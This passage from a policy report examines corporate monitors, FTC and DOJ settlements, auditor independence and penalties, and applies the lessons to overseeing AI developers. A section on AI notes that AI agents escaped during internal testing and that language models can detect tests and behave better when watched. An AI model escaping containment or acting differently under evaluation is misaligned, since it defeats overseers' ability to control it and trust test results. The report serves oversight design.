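ProPublica reports that a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. Most of these rules are easy to check with access to the training data and a working copy of the software. Lease records have dates, so a simple program could search the training data for anything too recent. To check runtime operation, the monitor could change a competitor's rents in the copy and see whether the recommendation for another building changes. A monitor who saw only RealPage's written policies could run neither test, so this access matters more here than interviews.

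RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices. This term is harder to check, because two experts could easily disagree about whether a redesigned feature still does either.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval "preliminary" in its summary, despite its headline, but WSOC-TV also describes the deal as approved and the document as a final judgment. It is too early to know how well the monitoring works.

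Some critics object to the rules themselves. In Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025), one said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". A monitor can't resolve this objection. If year-old data from competitors is enough to keep rents high, the monitor will correctly report that RealPage is obeying the order while tenants keep paying too much.

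### Numbers and judgment

The wording of Meta's privacy order with the FTC left the company plenty of room to argue that the gaps its assessor found were not violations. Its housing settlement left almost no room for such arguments, because compliance depended on the share of ads within a set limit. Guidehouse could check the 80.1% figure with a spreadsheet, and any other competent firm with the same four months of data would have got the same answer.

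Judges also prefer specific terms, and federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. Mehta refused to forbid Google from circumventing the judgment or retaliating against people, because the proposed wording was too vague (opinion reprinted in Picker 2025, *Antitrust*). A term that required an AI developer to have "reasonable safeguards" could have the same problem, as the FTC found in the *LabMD* case.

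But a numerical target is useful only if it measures the right thing. The parties negotiated Meta's targets for months and still left out how many people saw each ad. A requirement for "reasonable safeguards" is vague, but it would let an assessor object if a company followed the rules in a way that defeated their purpose.

The Microsoft committee found a useful middle course for judging whether documentation was "complete and accurate." That standard isn't numerical, and Microsoft's lawyers could have argued about it for years. But when an outsider wrote a program from the documentation, the committee could check whether it worked, and if it failed, the engineers could usually show why.

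### What would carry over to AI models

Numerical targets would suit the parts of AI safety that produce plenty of data. An outsider could check what percentage of a developer's test runs have complete logs, or how often a released model answers a fixed set of dangerous questions. As with Meta, the targets could start low and rise as the developer improves its system.

An evaluator could also adapt Guidehouse's use of imaginary users by planting fake incidents in a developer's logs and counting how many the developer's monitoring catches. This would test the monitoring without showing the evaluator any customer's private conversations.

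The Microsoft committee's method would work for a developer's own safety tests. Outside engineers could try to repeat a test using only the developer's written account of it. A very different result would mean that either the account was incomplete or the original result was unreliable.

Researchers can also test released models through ordinary accounts, as Imana and colleagues did with ads. This gives the public a check that does not depend on the monitor. But these tests wouldn't help with models that a company uses only internally, and the escapes that led to the White House accord happened during internal testing.

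Source code reveals less about an AI model than it did about Windows. An engineer can usually work out what an ordinary program will do by reading its code, but an AI model's behavior depends mostly on its billions of weights, which nobody can read in this way. A right to inspect the code would help an evaluator check the test environment and the monitoring tools. To learn about the model itself, the evaluator needs to run it, preferably also with its safeguards switched off.

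Coverage is also a poor target for preventing rare disasters. Meta's system could miss the limit on 10% of ads and still be a great improvement, because each ad does only a little harm. Containing AI agents 90% of the time would not be acceptable, because a single escape could be disastrous. Testing for rare failures also takes many attempts. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent tests, the true chance of escape could still be as high as about 1% per attempt, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of tests a day would see many escapes daily.

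Finally, unlike an ad, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. An evaluator could therefore measure its behavior in a test accurately and still not learn how it behaves in normal use. Evaluators would need records of real use to compare with their test results, and neither Guidehouse's table of totals nor the Microsoft committee's access to source code would have provided them.

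## Who chooses and pays the monitor

For most overseers, the company proposes candidates, the government approves one, and the company pays for the work. The process was more complicated for Microsoft's technical committee because Microsoft and the government shared the choice.

Most monitors are lawyers or consultants who would like further appointments, so they have reason to please both prosecutors and companies. Prosecutors can turn them down next time, which gives them a reason to look tough. But companies make the nominations, and the lawyers who advise those companies remember which monitors were difficult, so monitors also have a reason to look accommodating. Researchers use the term **capture** for an overseer coming to serve the company it is supposed to check. An overseer can also end up serving the agency that controls its appointment.

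In *Constraining Monitors* (2017), Veronica Root Martinez (then publishing as Veronica Root) argued that courts and legislators had failed to constrain monitors and that the main restraint on them was reputation. Bar associations are reluctant to police work that is only partly legal practice, and Root Martinez points out that monitors who aren't lawyers face no formal constraints. Most people qualified to test an AI model would be in that group.

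### Choosing the monitor

In the 2000s prosecutors often picked monitors themselves, usually people they knew or people their colleagues recommended. The most notorious case was Zimmer, a maker of hip and knee implants that prosecutors had accused of paying surgeons to use its products. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, gave the job to the firm of John Ashcroft, a former attorney general and Christie's former boss, and nobody else could bid. The 18-month contract was worth between $28 million and $52 million, according to Root (2014) in *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship*. Todd Haugh and Hui Chen write in *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that Ashcroft's firm billed $7.5 million for the first five months, with a single line on each bill for services rendered.

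The Justice Department issued its 2008 guidance on monitors four days before Congress questioned Ashcroft about the contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then looked at who had been getting these jobs. Larence (2009) reported in *Corporate Crime* that 48 of 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements required a monitor, and that companies had hired 42 different people or firms. At least 23 of the 42 had worked at the Justice Department, including eight in the office overseeing the agreement. On average, they had left the department 13 years earlier.

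Although these figures look like favoritism, five of the 13 monitored companies the GAO interviewed had specifically wanted a monitor with experience at the department. Five of the 13 worried that such a monitor might not be impartial, though none could point to an instance of bias by its own monitor.

Former prosecutors may also have reasons to go easy on companies, since many now defend them for a living. Galeotti's 2025 rules address one version of this problem by requiring candidates to notify any clients they represent before the same part of the department, and either get those clients' consent or drop their cases. Otherwise a monitor could be reporting to prosecutors about one company while asking them to be lenient with another.

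It is unclear how much influence a company gains from the power to nominate. In *The Corporate Monitor*, Khanna and Dickinson (2007) studied 25 settlements and concluded that the agency "in effect, chooses the monitor", because it could veto candidates and the company feared indictment. (Dickinson had inside knowledge as the independent expert at Monsanto.) Companies have more influence under the current rules because they draw up the list of candidates. But prosecutors can reject every candidate, and can offer their own list if the company seems unwilling or unable to propose anyone acceptable.

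The main methods of selection have different weaknesses:

| Who chooses | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Auditors under the White House accord | The company picks someone undemanding |
| The company, with an agency's approval | Facebook's assessors | The same, if the agency approves too easily |
| The government, from the company's list | Criminal Division monitors | Every name on the list suits the company |
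| The government alone | Zimmer's monitor | Favoritism and high fees |
| A judge | ZTE's first monitor | The judge may not know the field |
| Each side picks one, and those two pick a third | Microsoft's committee | The members may split along party lines |
| A random draw from a pool | Pollution auditors in an Indian experiment | There may be too few qualified candidates |

A monitor who answers to a judge has the least reason to please either side. Root describes a 1970s school desegregation case in Cleveland that shows the benefits and drawbacks of having a court appoint the monitor. The judge appointed a lawyer with no experience in the field, so the court also had to appoint experts to help. But when the school board complained about the lawyer's fees, the court cut the hourly rate.

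Lack of expertise is a problem with other ways of choosing a monitor too. Root Martinez writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that selection still heavily favors lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the company's failures were in engineering or finance.

Finding an expert without a conflict of interest can take a long time. Larence reported that the Justice Department usually needed about two months to select a monitor, but one selection took 15 months, and two other companies still had no monitor after more than 17 months. The department said it was hard to find candidates with the right experience and resources and no ties to the company. Finding them would probably be even harder in AI, because many of the people who can test the most advanced models have worked for a developer or rely on one for access.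 A very strict conflict rule might exclude nearly everyone who could do the job.

### Who pays, and who can fire the monitor

The company nearly always pays the monitor. The government gets extra supervision without spending its own money, so officials have little reason to keep the cost down.

The power to dismiss a monitor may matter more than the duty to pay one, because a monitor the company can't dismiss can displease it and still get paid. Khanna and Dickinson found no agreement that explicitly let the company replace its monitor. The GAO surveyed companies about their contracts with monitors and got 13 replies. Seven contracts did not address ending the job early, three prohibited the company from doing so, and one allowed it if the Justice Department agreed.

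An auditor under the White House accord has no guaranteed protection of this kind, and the company can usually hire someone else the next year. Facebook's assessor is in between, because only a committee of independent directors can remove it.

Root discusses several ways to change who pays or who checks the bill:

- The government could pay some or all of the cost, perhaps out of the company's fine, which would give officials a reason to negotiate.
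- A judge could review the fees, as courts do in large bankruptcies with the help of fee examiners. This wouldn't help with a non-prosecution agreement, which involves no judge.
- Monitors who are lawyers could follow their profession's rule against excessive fees, but other monitors would escape it.

A flat fee would stop a monitor from padding the hours, but it would also reward a monitor for doing as little as possible. Haugh and Chen would rather pay monitors for proven results, such as measurable changes in employees' behavior. But monitors would then have a financial reason to report success, so somebody else would have to measure the results.

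### Overseers who were too close to the company

Megan Gray criticized the FTC's privacy "audits" in 2018, and Google's were among the worst examples. Google had been under an FTC order since 2011, and its assessor checked seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy program and employees working on it. Gray called the points "so vague or duplicative as to be meaningless". The accounting profession had already published detailed privacy criteria, but Google, like Facebook, used its own checklist instead.

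The public version of Google's first assessment is 22 pages long and covers the whole company. It doesn't mention that Google allegedly misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking during the same period, although the FTC obtained a $22.5 million penalty for this in 2012.

Gray's evidence of weak assessments doesn't prove that the assessors were trying to please Google. They may have done only the limited job that the order allowed. The FTC could also have objected. In 2017 it brought a case against Upromise, a rewards company, partly because Upromise had submitted assessments that were too narrow. So the agency can punish a company for a poor assessment, but only if someone at the agency reads it critically.

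More direct evidence comes from Promontory, a consulting firm that reviewed old transactions for the bank Standard Chartered between 2009 and 2011 to identify those involving countries or parties under US sanctions. Promontory also gave its reports to New York's banking regulator. In August 2015 the regulator concluded that the firm had shown "a lack of independent judgment", as Fox Business' *NY state bank regulator, consultant Promontory reach settlement agreement* reports. Promontory had changed some of its wording at the request of the bank's outside lawyers.

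The regulator cut off Promontory's access to confidential supervisory information, which the firm needed for much of its work with New York banks. Promontory accused the regulator of "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016). Fifteen days later it settled for $15 million and agreed not to take on new work of this kind for six months. In the settlement, the firm acknowledged that any report it gives the regulator must be objective and reflect "its best independent judgment" (New York State Department of Financial Services, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*).

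Some people thought Promontory had done nothing unusual. Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* describes the conduct as legal analysis. Daniel Fischel, an expert witness hired for the case, argued that consultants commonly talk to their clients and may do better work as a result, according to his firm's account, Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015). He was right that some contact is useful, since a company should be able to point out a wrong date or a misread spreadsheet, but the company's lawyers should not soften the consultant's conclusions. A regulator can usually tell corrections from softened conclusions if the consultant has to keep every draft and every comment from the company.

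Zagaris calls Promontory a monitor, but the bank had hired it as a consultant before reaching any settlement with New York. The case is therefore most relevant to auditors that companies hire voluntarily, including those under the White House accord.

The Independent Foreclosure Review was a much larger failure, though it is weaker evidence of capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, federal regulators found serious errors in how mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, had foreclosed on homes. *Foreclosure Review* (Evans, 2013) reports that consent orders issued in April 2011 required 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to review their files. Two more servicers signed orders later. The consultants were supposed to find every borrower who had suffered financial harm. In 2013, after the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion, the regulators gave up on almost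 all the reviews and had the servicers pay broad categories of borrowers instead.

Representative Maxine Waters complained that using contractors "paid by the servicers themselves" had not made the review any more independent (American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews*). But GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) mostly blamed the regulators, who had given the consultants overly broad guidance and done little to check that they treated similar borrowers alike. Even fully independent consultants would have struggled without a common method. The consultants' enormous bills are also hard to explain by capture alone, because the servicers had good reason to want a quick, cheap review.

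### The Gujarat experiment

These cases cannot show what the same overseers would have reported if somebody else had hired them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan directly tested whether auditors' reports depend on who hires them.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's pollution and reports it to the state regulator. When the study began, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories, left 240 of them under this system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which lasted two years. Under the new system:

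- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than factories usually paid;
- technical staff went back to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit and measured the pollution again (a **back-check**);
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

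The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was complying. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings, mainly because the worst polluters cut back.

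This is the best causal evidence available on who should choose and pay an auditor, but there are several reasons to be careful about applying it to corporate monitors:

- The researchers changed everything at once. Central payment without back-checks might have achieved much less.
- Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney again. A monitor often has to judge whether a company's controls are adequate, and two honest monitors could disagree.
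- Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job. If only three organizations can evaluate an advanced AI model, choosing among them at random will not change much.
- False reports were routine in Gujarat. An American monitor who invented results would risk a lucrative career, so there may be less dishonesty to remove.

Bond ratings provide some evidence that payment also affects professional judgment. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while investors were paying. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose to about Moody's level. Something else could have changed in 1974, since this was not a randomized experiment,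 but a bond rating is closer to a monitor's report than a soot measurement is.

### Twitter's complaint about the FTC

Twitter accused the FTC of the opposite kind of capture. In May 2022 the company had agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter FTC order for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for account security. The order required an outside assessor, and Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and soon cut much of its staff. Ernst & Young withdrew in early 2023 without finishing an assessment.

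In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court in San Francisco to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. X relied heavily on testimony from David Roque, an Ernst & Young partner, who said that conversations with FTC staff had left him feeling they were trying to influence the result of the assessment before it began. X argued that the FTC had pressured the firm to produce a negative report. The government replied that its staff had only insisted on the thorough assessment that the order required, and that the upheaval at Twitter gave them good reason to be concerned.

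Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson rejected X's motion in November 2023. He held that Musk had to testify and that the court had no power to end or rewrite the order, because the FTC had issued it. He therefore did not decide whether the FTC had put improper pressure on Ernst & Young.

Both sides could be describing the same conversations honestly. After PricewaterhouseCoopers' favorable reports on Facebook, the FTC had good reason to tell a new assessor that it expected more than a checklist. But an assessor could easily think the agency was demanding unfavorable findings when it asked for a tough assessment, especially if the agency is already investigating the company. The company can then dismiss whatever the assessor finds as the result of agency pressure.

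It would help if the agency put its instructions to the monitor in writing and copied the company. Galeotti's rules for Justice Department monitors already require joint meetings at least twice a year, although prosecutors and monitors can still talk privately. Some private contact is necessary because a monitor may need to report that the company is hiding something.

In a 2014 article, Root questioned whether complete independence is the right goal, arguing that a monitor serves both sides by reporting to the government and advising the company on how to obey the law. She proposed a legal privilege that would keep communications among the monitor, the company and the government confidential from everyone else, so that the company would speak more freely. She acknowledged that a closer relationship could lead to capture, but thought the government's full access to those communications would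 prevent it. This safeguard is reasonable only if officials use their access, and the FTC received its assessments of Google and Facebook for years without demanding better ones.

### Complaints about fees and scope

Companies complain about monitors who do too much at least as often as the companies' critics complain about monitors who do too little. Eight of the 13 companies that the GAO interviewed had concerns about what their monitor cost or how the monitor worked. Larence reported hourly rates from $290 to $895 and total monthly bills from $8,000 to $2.1 million. One company said that 20 to 30 of its monitor's lawyers were billing it every day. The monitor's team attended a community service organization's meeting at the company, although the case was about securities fraud. Another monitor submitted none of the required reports for two years, then sent a small company unexpectedly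 large bills for the final phase.

Many of these complaints never reached prosecutors. Four companies knew they could raise their concerns with the Justice Department, but three of them were reluctant because they feared repercussions. A company that asked a US attorney to intervene over fees had to work them out with the monitor, and signed a contract it considered too expensive.

Khanna and Dickinson describe a related problem, "scope creep", in which a monitor gradually takes on more than the company thought it had agreed to. They attribute this partly to the order of the negotiations. The two sides argue first about the charges, then about the fine and the type of agreement, and only at the end about the monitor. By then, the company's lawyers may not want to risk the deal by disputing vague wording about the monitor's role.

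Some early monitors had considerable power. In 2006 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb dismissed its chief executive and its top lawyer on its monitor's recommendation. A 2007 agreement with Aibel Group, which had violated the law against foreign bribery, gave the monitor the final say if it and the company could not agree on a recommendation. A little over a year later, Aibel gave up on the agreement and pleaded guilty. Root suspects that the monitor's demands had become too much for the company, though the only reason stated in the plea is that Aibel had failed to meet its obligations despite a substantial effort. Later agreements let prosecutors settle such disagreements.

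Some of these complaints have good answers. Nine of the 13 companies that answered the GAO's survey thought their monitor's total pay was reasonable. The samples were small, and the GAO warned against generalizing from them, but they hardly suggest that most monitors were overcharging. The broad wording is useful because a monitor can't know exactly what needs investigating before seeing the company from the inside. At Willbros Group, an energy contractor, the monitor came across new incidents serious enough to discuss with prosecutors, which benefited the public even though the company may have wanted a narrower review.

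The department's 2025 limits on rates and budgets should prevent fees like those in the Zimmer case. They do less about vague instructions to monitors, which the department and the company could make clearer by negotiating the monitor's job at the same time as the fine.

### Which features have evidence behind them

The Gujarat results support combining three measures, which are taking the choice of auditor away from the company, paying the auditor from a common fund, and having someone else repeat part of the work (a back-check). Back-checks would suit AI developers particularly well because a second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of a model. A large difference between the results would need an explanation. Even if there were only a few qualified evaluators, one could check another's work.

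Individual cases also give reasonable support for not letting the company write the criteria. Google's seven points and the inconsistent foreclosure reviews both suggest that the agency should specify a method before the work starts. The Promontory case supports a duty to keep drafts. These are inferences from things that went wrong, and nobody has tested whether the remedies work.

Other popular ideas have been argued for but not tested. No study seems to have compared monitors appointed by judges with monitors chosen by prosecutors, although a judge's appointee would plausibly be more independent. The rule that a company can't hire its monitor for two years after the monitorship ends is also untested, and it doesn't stop the monitor from working for the company's competitors. Haugh and Chen want public calls for candidates, and a federal Office of Monitorships that would develop common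 methods and record what worked. The office could at least collect the data needed to test all these proposals, but Haugh and Chen don't expect the current administration to create it.

AI companies could adopt the measures with the best evidence without waiting for an order. The signatories of the White House accord could pay into a shared fund, let an outside body assign their auditors and agree to back-checks. As described publicly, the accord does not require any of these measures.

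## Penalties for breach and the record of repeat violations

Even an independent monitor with good access can only report a breach. The company's main reason to comply is what the government or a judge might do next, which could range from a letter to a criminal trial.

### From a warning letter to a criminal trial

From mildest to most severe, the main sanctions are:

1. **Notice and cure.** Before prosecutors act on a breach of a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they usually have to notify the company in writing and give it about 30 days to explain what happened and what it has done about it. Some consent decrees go further and let the company fix the problem before the government can return to court. FTC orders usually have no such grace period.
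2. **A longer term.** Prosecutors can often extend the agreement, along with the monitor's appointment, by up to a year.
3. **Civil penalties.** The government can ask a federal court to fine a company for violating an FTC order, up to a maximum for each violation.
4. **Civil contempt.** If a company disobeys a court order, the judge can fine it until it complies or make it compensate whoever it harmed. Nobody has to prove that the company disobeyed on purpose.
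5. **Criminal contempt.** This punishes past disobedience, so complying later does not cancel it. The prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the company disobeyed willfully, and a large fine requires a jury trial if the company wants one.
6. **Revived prosecution.** Prosecutors take the suspended charges to trial.

No single instrument comes with all six. A company that violates an FTC order, for example, risks contempt only if a court has also ordered it to comply.

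Contempt also requires a clear order. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not find civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct. Vague terms like those in the *LabMD* order would therefore be very hard to enforce through contempt.

### How the FTC counts violations

The maximum civil penalty for violating an FTC order is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise such figures for inflation every January. They did not in 2026 because the government shutdown had prevented the release of the October 2025 price index needed for the calculation, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

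The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Under the FTC Act, each violation is a separate offense, but if a company continually fails to obey an order, each day counts as one (US Supreme Court, *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co*, 1975). Congress wanted daily penalties because a single fine would be too small a deterrent. A House committee warned that without them, a company could ignore an order to undo an illegal merger after "the mere payment of a $5,000 fine" (quoted in US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, *United States v. Papercraft Corporation*, 1975).

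Counting violations by the day suits a breach that continues until the company acts to end it. If a company breaks an order through many separate acts, courts count the acts. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods Corporation*, which concerned illegal discounts, the court counted each sale because each violation ended when the sale did. In *United States v. JB Williams Company, Inc* (1973), heard in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the government counted 100 broadcasts of 11 television advertisements as 100 violations.

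Mass mailings can produce millions of violations. Reader's Digest mailed promotional material that looked like checks, which an FTC order prohibited. The trial judge counted each letter as a violation, for a total of 17,940,521, but imposed a penalty of only $1.75 million, or less than ten cents a letter (Third Circuit's *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*).

### An audit that arrives 90 days late

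Suppose an FTC order requires an AI lab to deliver an outside audit of its containment tests by 1 March, and the lab withholds the audit until 30 May. The maximum penalty could be any of these:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The missed deadline | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day the audit is late | 90 | $4,777,920 |
| Each day, for each of four models that needs its own audit | 360 | $19,111,680 |
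| Each view of a web page that falsely says the audit is finished | 1,000,000 | $53,088,000,000 |

The daily count is the most natural one here, because the lab could end the violation at any time by handing over the audit. The government could multiply that count by four only if the order made each model's audit a separate duty. The web page would be a different violation, but only if the order prohibited false statements about audits.

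These are maximums, and a judge can impose much less. Courts consider the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, what it gained from the violation, and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. A withheld audit might cause no measurable injury, so the government would have to rely mostly on the lab's bad faith and the need to uphold the agency's authority.

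Past cases suggest the likely discount from the maximum penalty. Daniel Chapter One, which sold supplements as cancer treatments, knowingly violated an FTC order for 784 days. At the maximum of $16,000 a day, it would have owed about $12.5 million, but the court awarded $3,528,000, or 28% of that. At the same rate, the lab would pay about $1.3 million for the late audit. For the million page views, it would pay about $98,000 at the Reader's Digest rate, or about $5.6 million at the rate in Facebook's case, where a $5 billion penalty covered about 900 million page views. The choice of counting rule therefore changes the actual penalty much less than it changes the maximum.

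Even the full $4.8 million is only about four hours' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. A lab might gladly pay that to keep a damaging audit from the government until after a major product launch.

Civil contempt could be much more effective. In early 2023, Twitter was slow to hand over records from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. A federal judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. Ten days' delay would have brought the fine to more than $51 million, over ten times the FTC's maximum for the lab's 90 days. The judge could impose this fine because Twitter was disobeying a court order, whereas the FTC could not, on its own authority, impose one on a lab that disobeyed an agency order.

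### What Google, Twitter and Ericsson paid

| Company | Penalty | Annual revenue | Penalty as a share of revenue | Time from breach to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $22.5 million | About $50 billion (2012) | 0.045% | At most 13 months |
| Twitter | $150 million | About $5.1 billion (2021) | 3% | Nine years |
| Ericsson | $206.7 million | About $25 billion (2023) | 0.8% | At most three years and four months |

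Twitter's figure is for 2021 because Elon Musk took the company private in October 2022, before it had published that year's full results. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

Google accepted an FTC order in October 2011 that barred it from misrepresenting how much control people had over their information. The FTC said that for several months in 2011 and 2012, Google placed advertising cookies on the computers of users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them that Safari's default settings would block such cookies. The Wall Street Journal exposed this in February 2012 (Inside Privacy), and the government sued and settled that August.

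The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked the judge to reject the settlement. It calculated that if only one Safari user in a thousand had seen the false statement, the maximum penalty would be more than $3 billion. The FTC replied that it had not accused Google of costing consumers money or of earning much from the cookies. The judge found the penalty reasonable and let Google deny any violation (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, 2012).

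FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz said companies that broke their orders would pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". This may have been true of Google, since leaving the cookies off would have cost it little. But Google (2013) reported revenues of $50 billion for the year, so the penalty equaled about four hours of sales.

Twitter had been under an FTC order since March 2011. It used account-security details for advertising without disclosing it from May 2013 to September 2019, which led to the $150 million penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*. Twitter disclosed the problem in 2019, according to The Record's *Twitter fined $150 million by FTC for alleged privacy violations*, but did not settle until 25 May 2022. The court approved the settlement order the next day (Digital Policy Alert).

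The penalty was about $1.07 for each of the more than 140 million people who had given Twitter their details. The practice continued for more than six years, even though the 2011 order required an outside assessment every two years. Those assessments covered Twitter's security program, not its advertising, so they could miss the problem much as PwC's reports on Facebook did.

Ericsson's breach most resembles an AI lab withholding an audit. The Swedish telecommunications company signed a deferred prosecution agreement over foreign bribery in December 2019, paid about $1 billion and accepted a monitor. It then withheld information from prosecutors about possible misconduct in Iraq and other countries. In October 2021, the Justice Department contacted the company about a breach, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

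On 21 March 2023, Ericsson pleaded guilty to the original charges. The new penalty of $206,728,848 included the amount taken off its 2019 penalty for cooperating. The court also put the company on probation until June 2024, and Ericsson agreed to keep its monitor for another year, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson* (2023).

Prosecutors could revive the charges because Ericsson had withheld information. They did not have to prove a new bribe, since the company had already admitted to the old ones. A lab that had signed a similar agreement would have a stronger reason to hand over an audit than one that faced only the FTC's daily penalty. Even so, the plea came 17 months after prosecutors raised the breach. Twitter's penalty took nine years, long enough for an AI developer to replace its models many times.

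### How often prosecutors act on a breach

Ericsson's case was unusual. *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019) counted 535 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies since 1992 and found only seven cases in which the Justice Department had acted on a breach. The department extended the agreement in four of them and prosecuted the company in the other three. Ericsson's plea and the department's finding that Boeing had breached its agreement both came after that count.

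The report, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, also identified 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after signing such an agreement. Of these, 24 received at least one more agreement and 25 pleaded guilty to later crimes (some did both). Twelve of the companies faced the second case before their first agreement expired, and another nine faced it within 18 months of the agreement's end. Claypool found that none of those 21 was held accountable for breaching its agreement.

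These figures are good evidence that prosecutors rarely punish breaches, but weaker evidence of whether the agreements work. Nearly all of the 38 are among the world's largest companies, with huge workforces and many subsidiaries, so some would probably have offended again under any kind of settlement. A new case brought during an agreement can concern crimes committed before it. The count also combines companies that had monitors with those that didn't.

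### Do monitored companies offend less?

Only one study seems to have directly tested whether monitors reduce repeat violations. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examined 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that publicly listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. It counted each company's later violations using a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies.

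Prosecutors tend to send monitors to the worst cases, so the totals are not directly comparable. Companies that had to pay more were much more likely to get a monitor. Companies that had reported themselves were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one, and companies with more independent directors were also less likely to get one.

Suppose a company with a monitor goes from ten violations a year to eight, while a company without one stays at four. The monitored company still has twice as many violations, even though only it improved. The researchers therefore compared the change at monitored companies with the change at the others, a method called difference-in-differences. Here, that method would attribute a drop of two violations a year to the monitor.

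In one study, monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than unmonitored companies while the monitor was there. After the monitor left, the difference mostly disappeared.

The method does not completely solve the selection problem. A company that gets a monitor after an exceptionally bad period might have improved anyway, and prosecutors may know things about a company that are not in any database. Monitored companies also had to make more changes of other kinds. For example, 78% had to change their boards, compared with 40% of the rest.

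To deal with this, Gallo and colleagues compared the two groups' trends before the agreements and found no significant difference. They also got similar results when they compared companies with similar agreements and governance. It also helps that the use of monitors depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with how bad a company is. The result is fairly convincing, though the lowest estimate, 18%, was only weakly significant.

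The study's estimate of 8 to 12 fewer violations per company applies the percentages to an average of 46 violations over 20 years. A typical agreement lasts about two and a half years, so the reduction in that time would be closer to one violation.

It is less clear what kind of behavior improved. Employment and environmental cases made up 62% of the violations in the data, while nearly half of the monitors were appointed over foreign bribery. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out violations of the type that had led to the agreement. Monitors may make companies more careful in general, but the study offers little evidence on whether they prevent the specific crime they were appointed to address, and even less on whether they prevent rare disasters.

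The data also include only violations that led to a penalty. If regulators went easier on a company because it already had a monitor, its record would look better than its behavior. The researchers found no drop in environmental inspections while monitors were in place. A monitor can uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one.

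Shirley's working paper *Crime and Punishment* (2023) compares companies that signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements between 2003 and 2018 with those that pleaded guilty in the same period. The companies with agreements were less likely to be prosecuted again, but more likely to violate regulations afterwards. These results are hard to interpret because prosecutors decide whom to charge and might be reluctant to charge a company they had recently claimed to be reforming. The paper also doesn't separate the effect of monitors from that of the agreements' other terms.

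Better evidence will be hard to get because the government does not measure corporate crime rates (Lund and Sarin 2021, *Corporate Crime and Punishment*). There seems to be no comparable study of FTC assessors, monitors under civil consent decrees, or technical committees, which are the kinds of overseer an AI developer would be most likely to get from a civil settlement.

Monitors cost companies roughly 2% of net income in fees. Gallo and colleagues also found a lasting fall in innovation at monitored companies, measured through patents, which would worry an AI developer. They suggest that this fall might explain why managers relax their compliance efforts once the monitor has gone. Companies' attitudes to compliance, which the researchers inferred from what executives said on calls with investors, also improved only temporarily in most cases. The improvement lasted longer when the monitor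 had done similar work before or stayed longer.

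## How orders are changed or ended early

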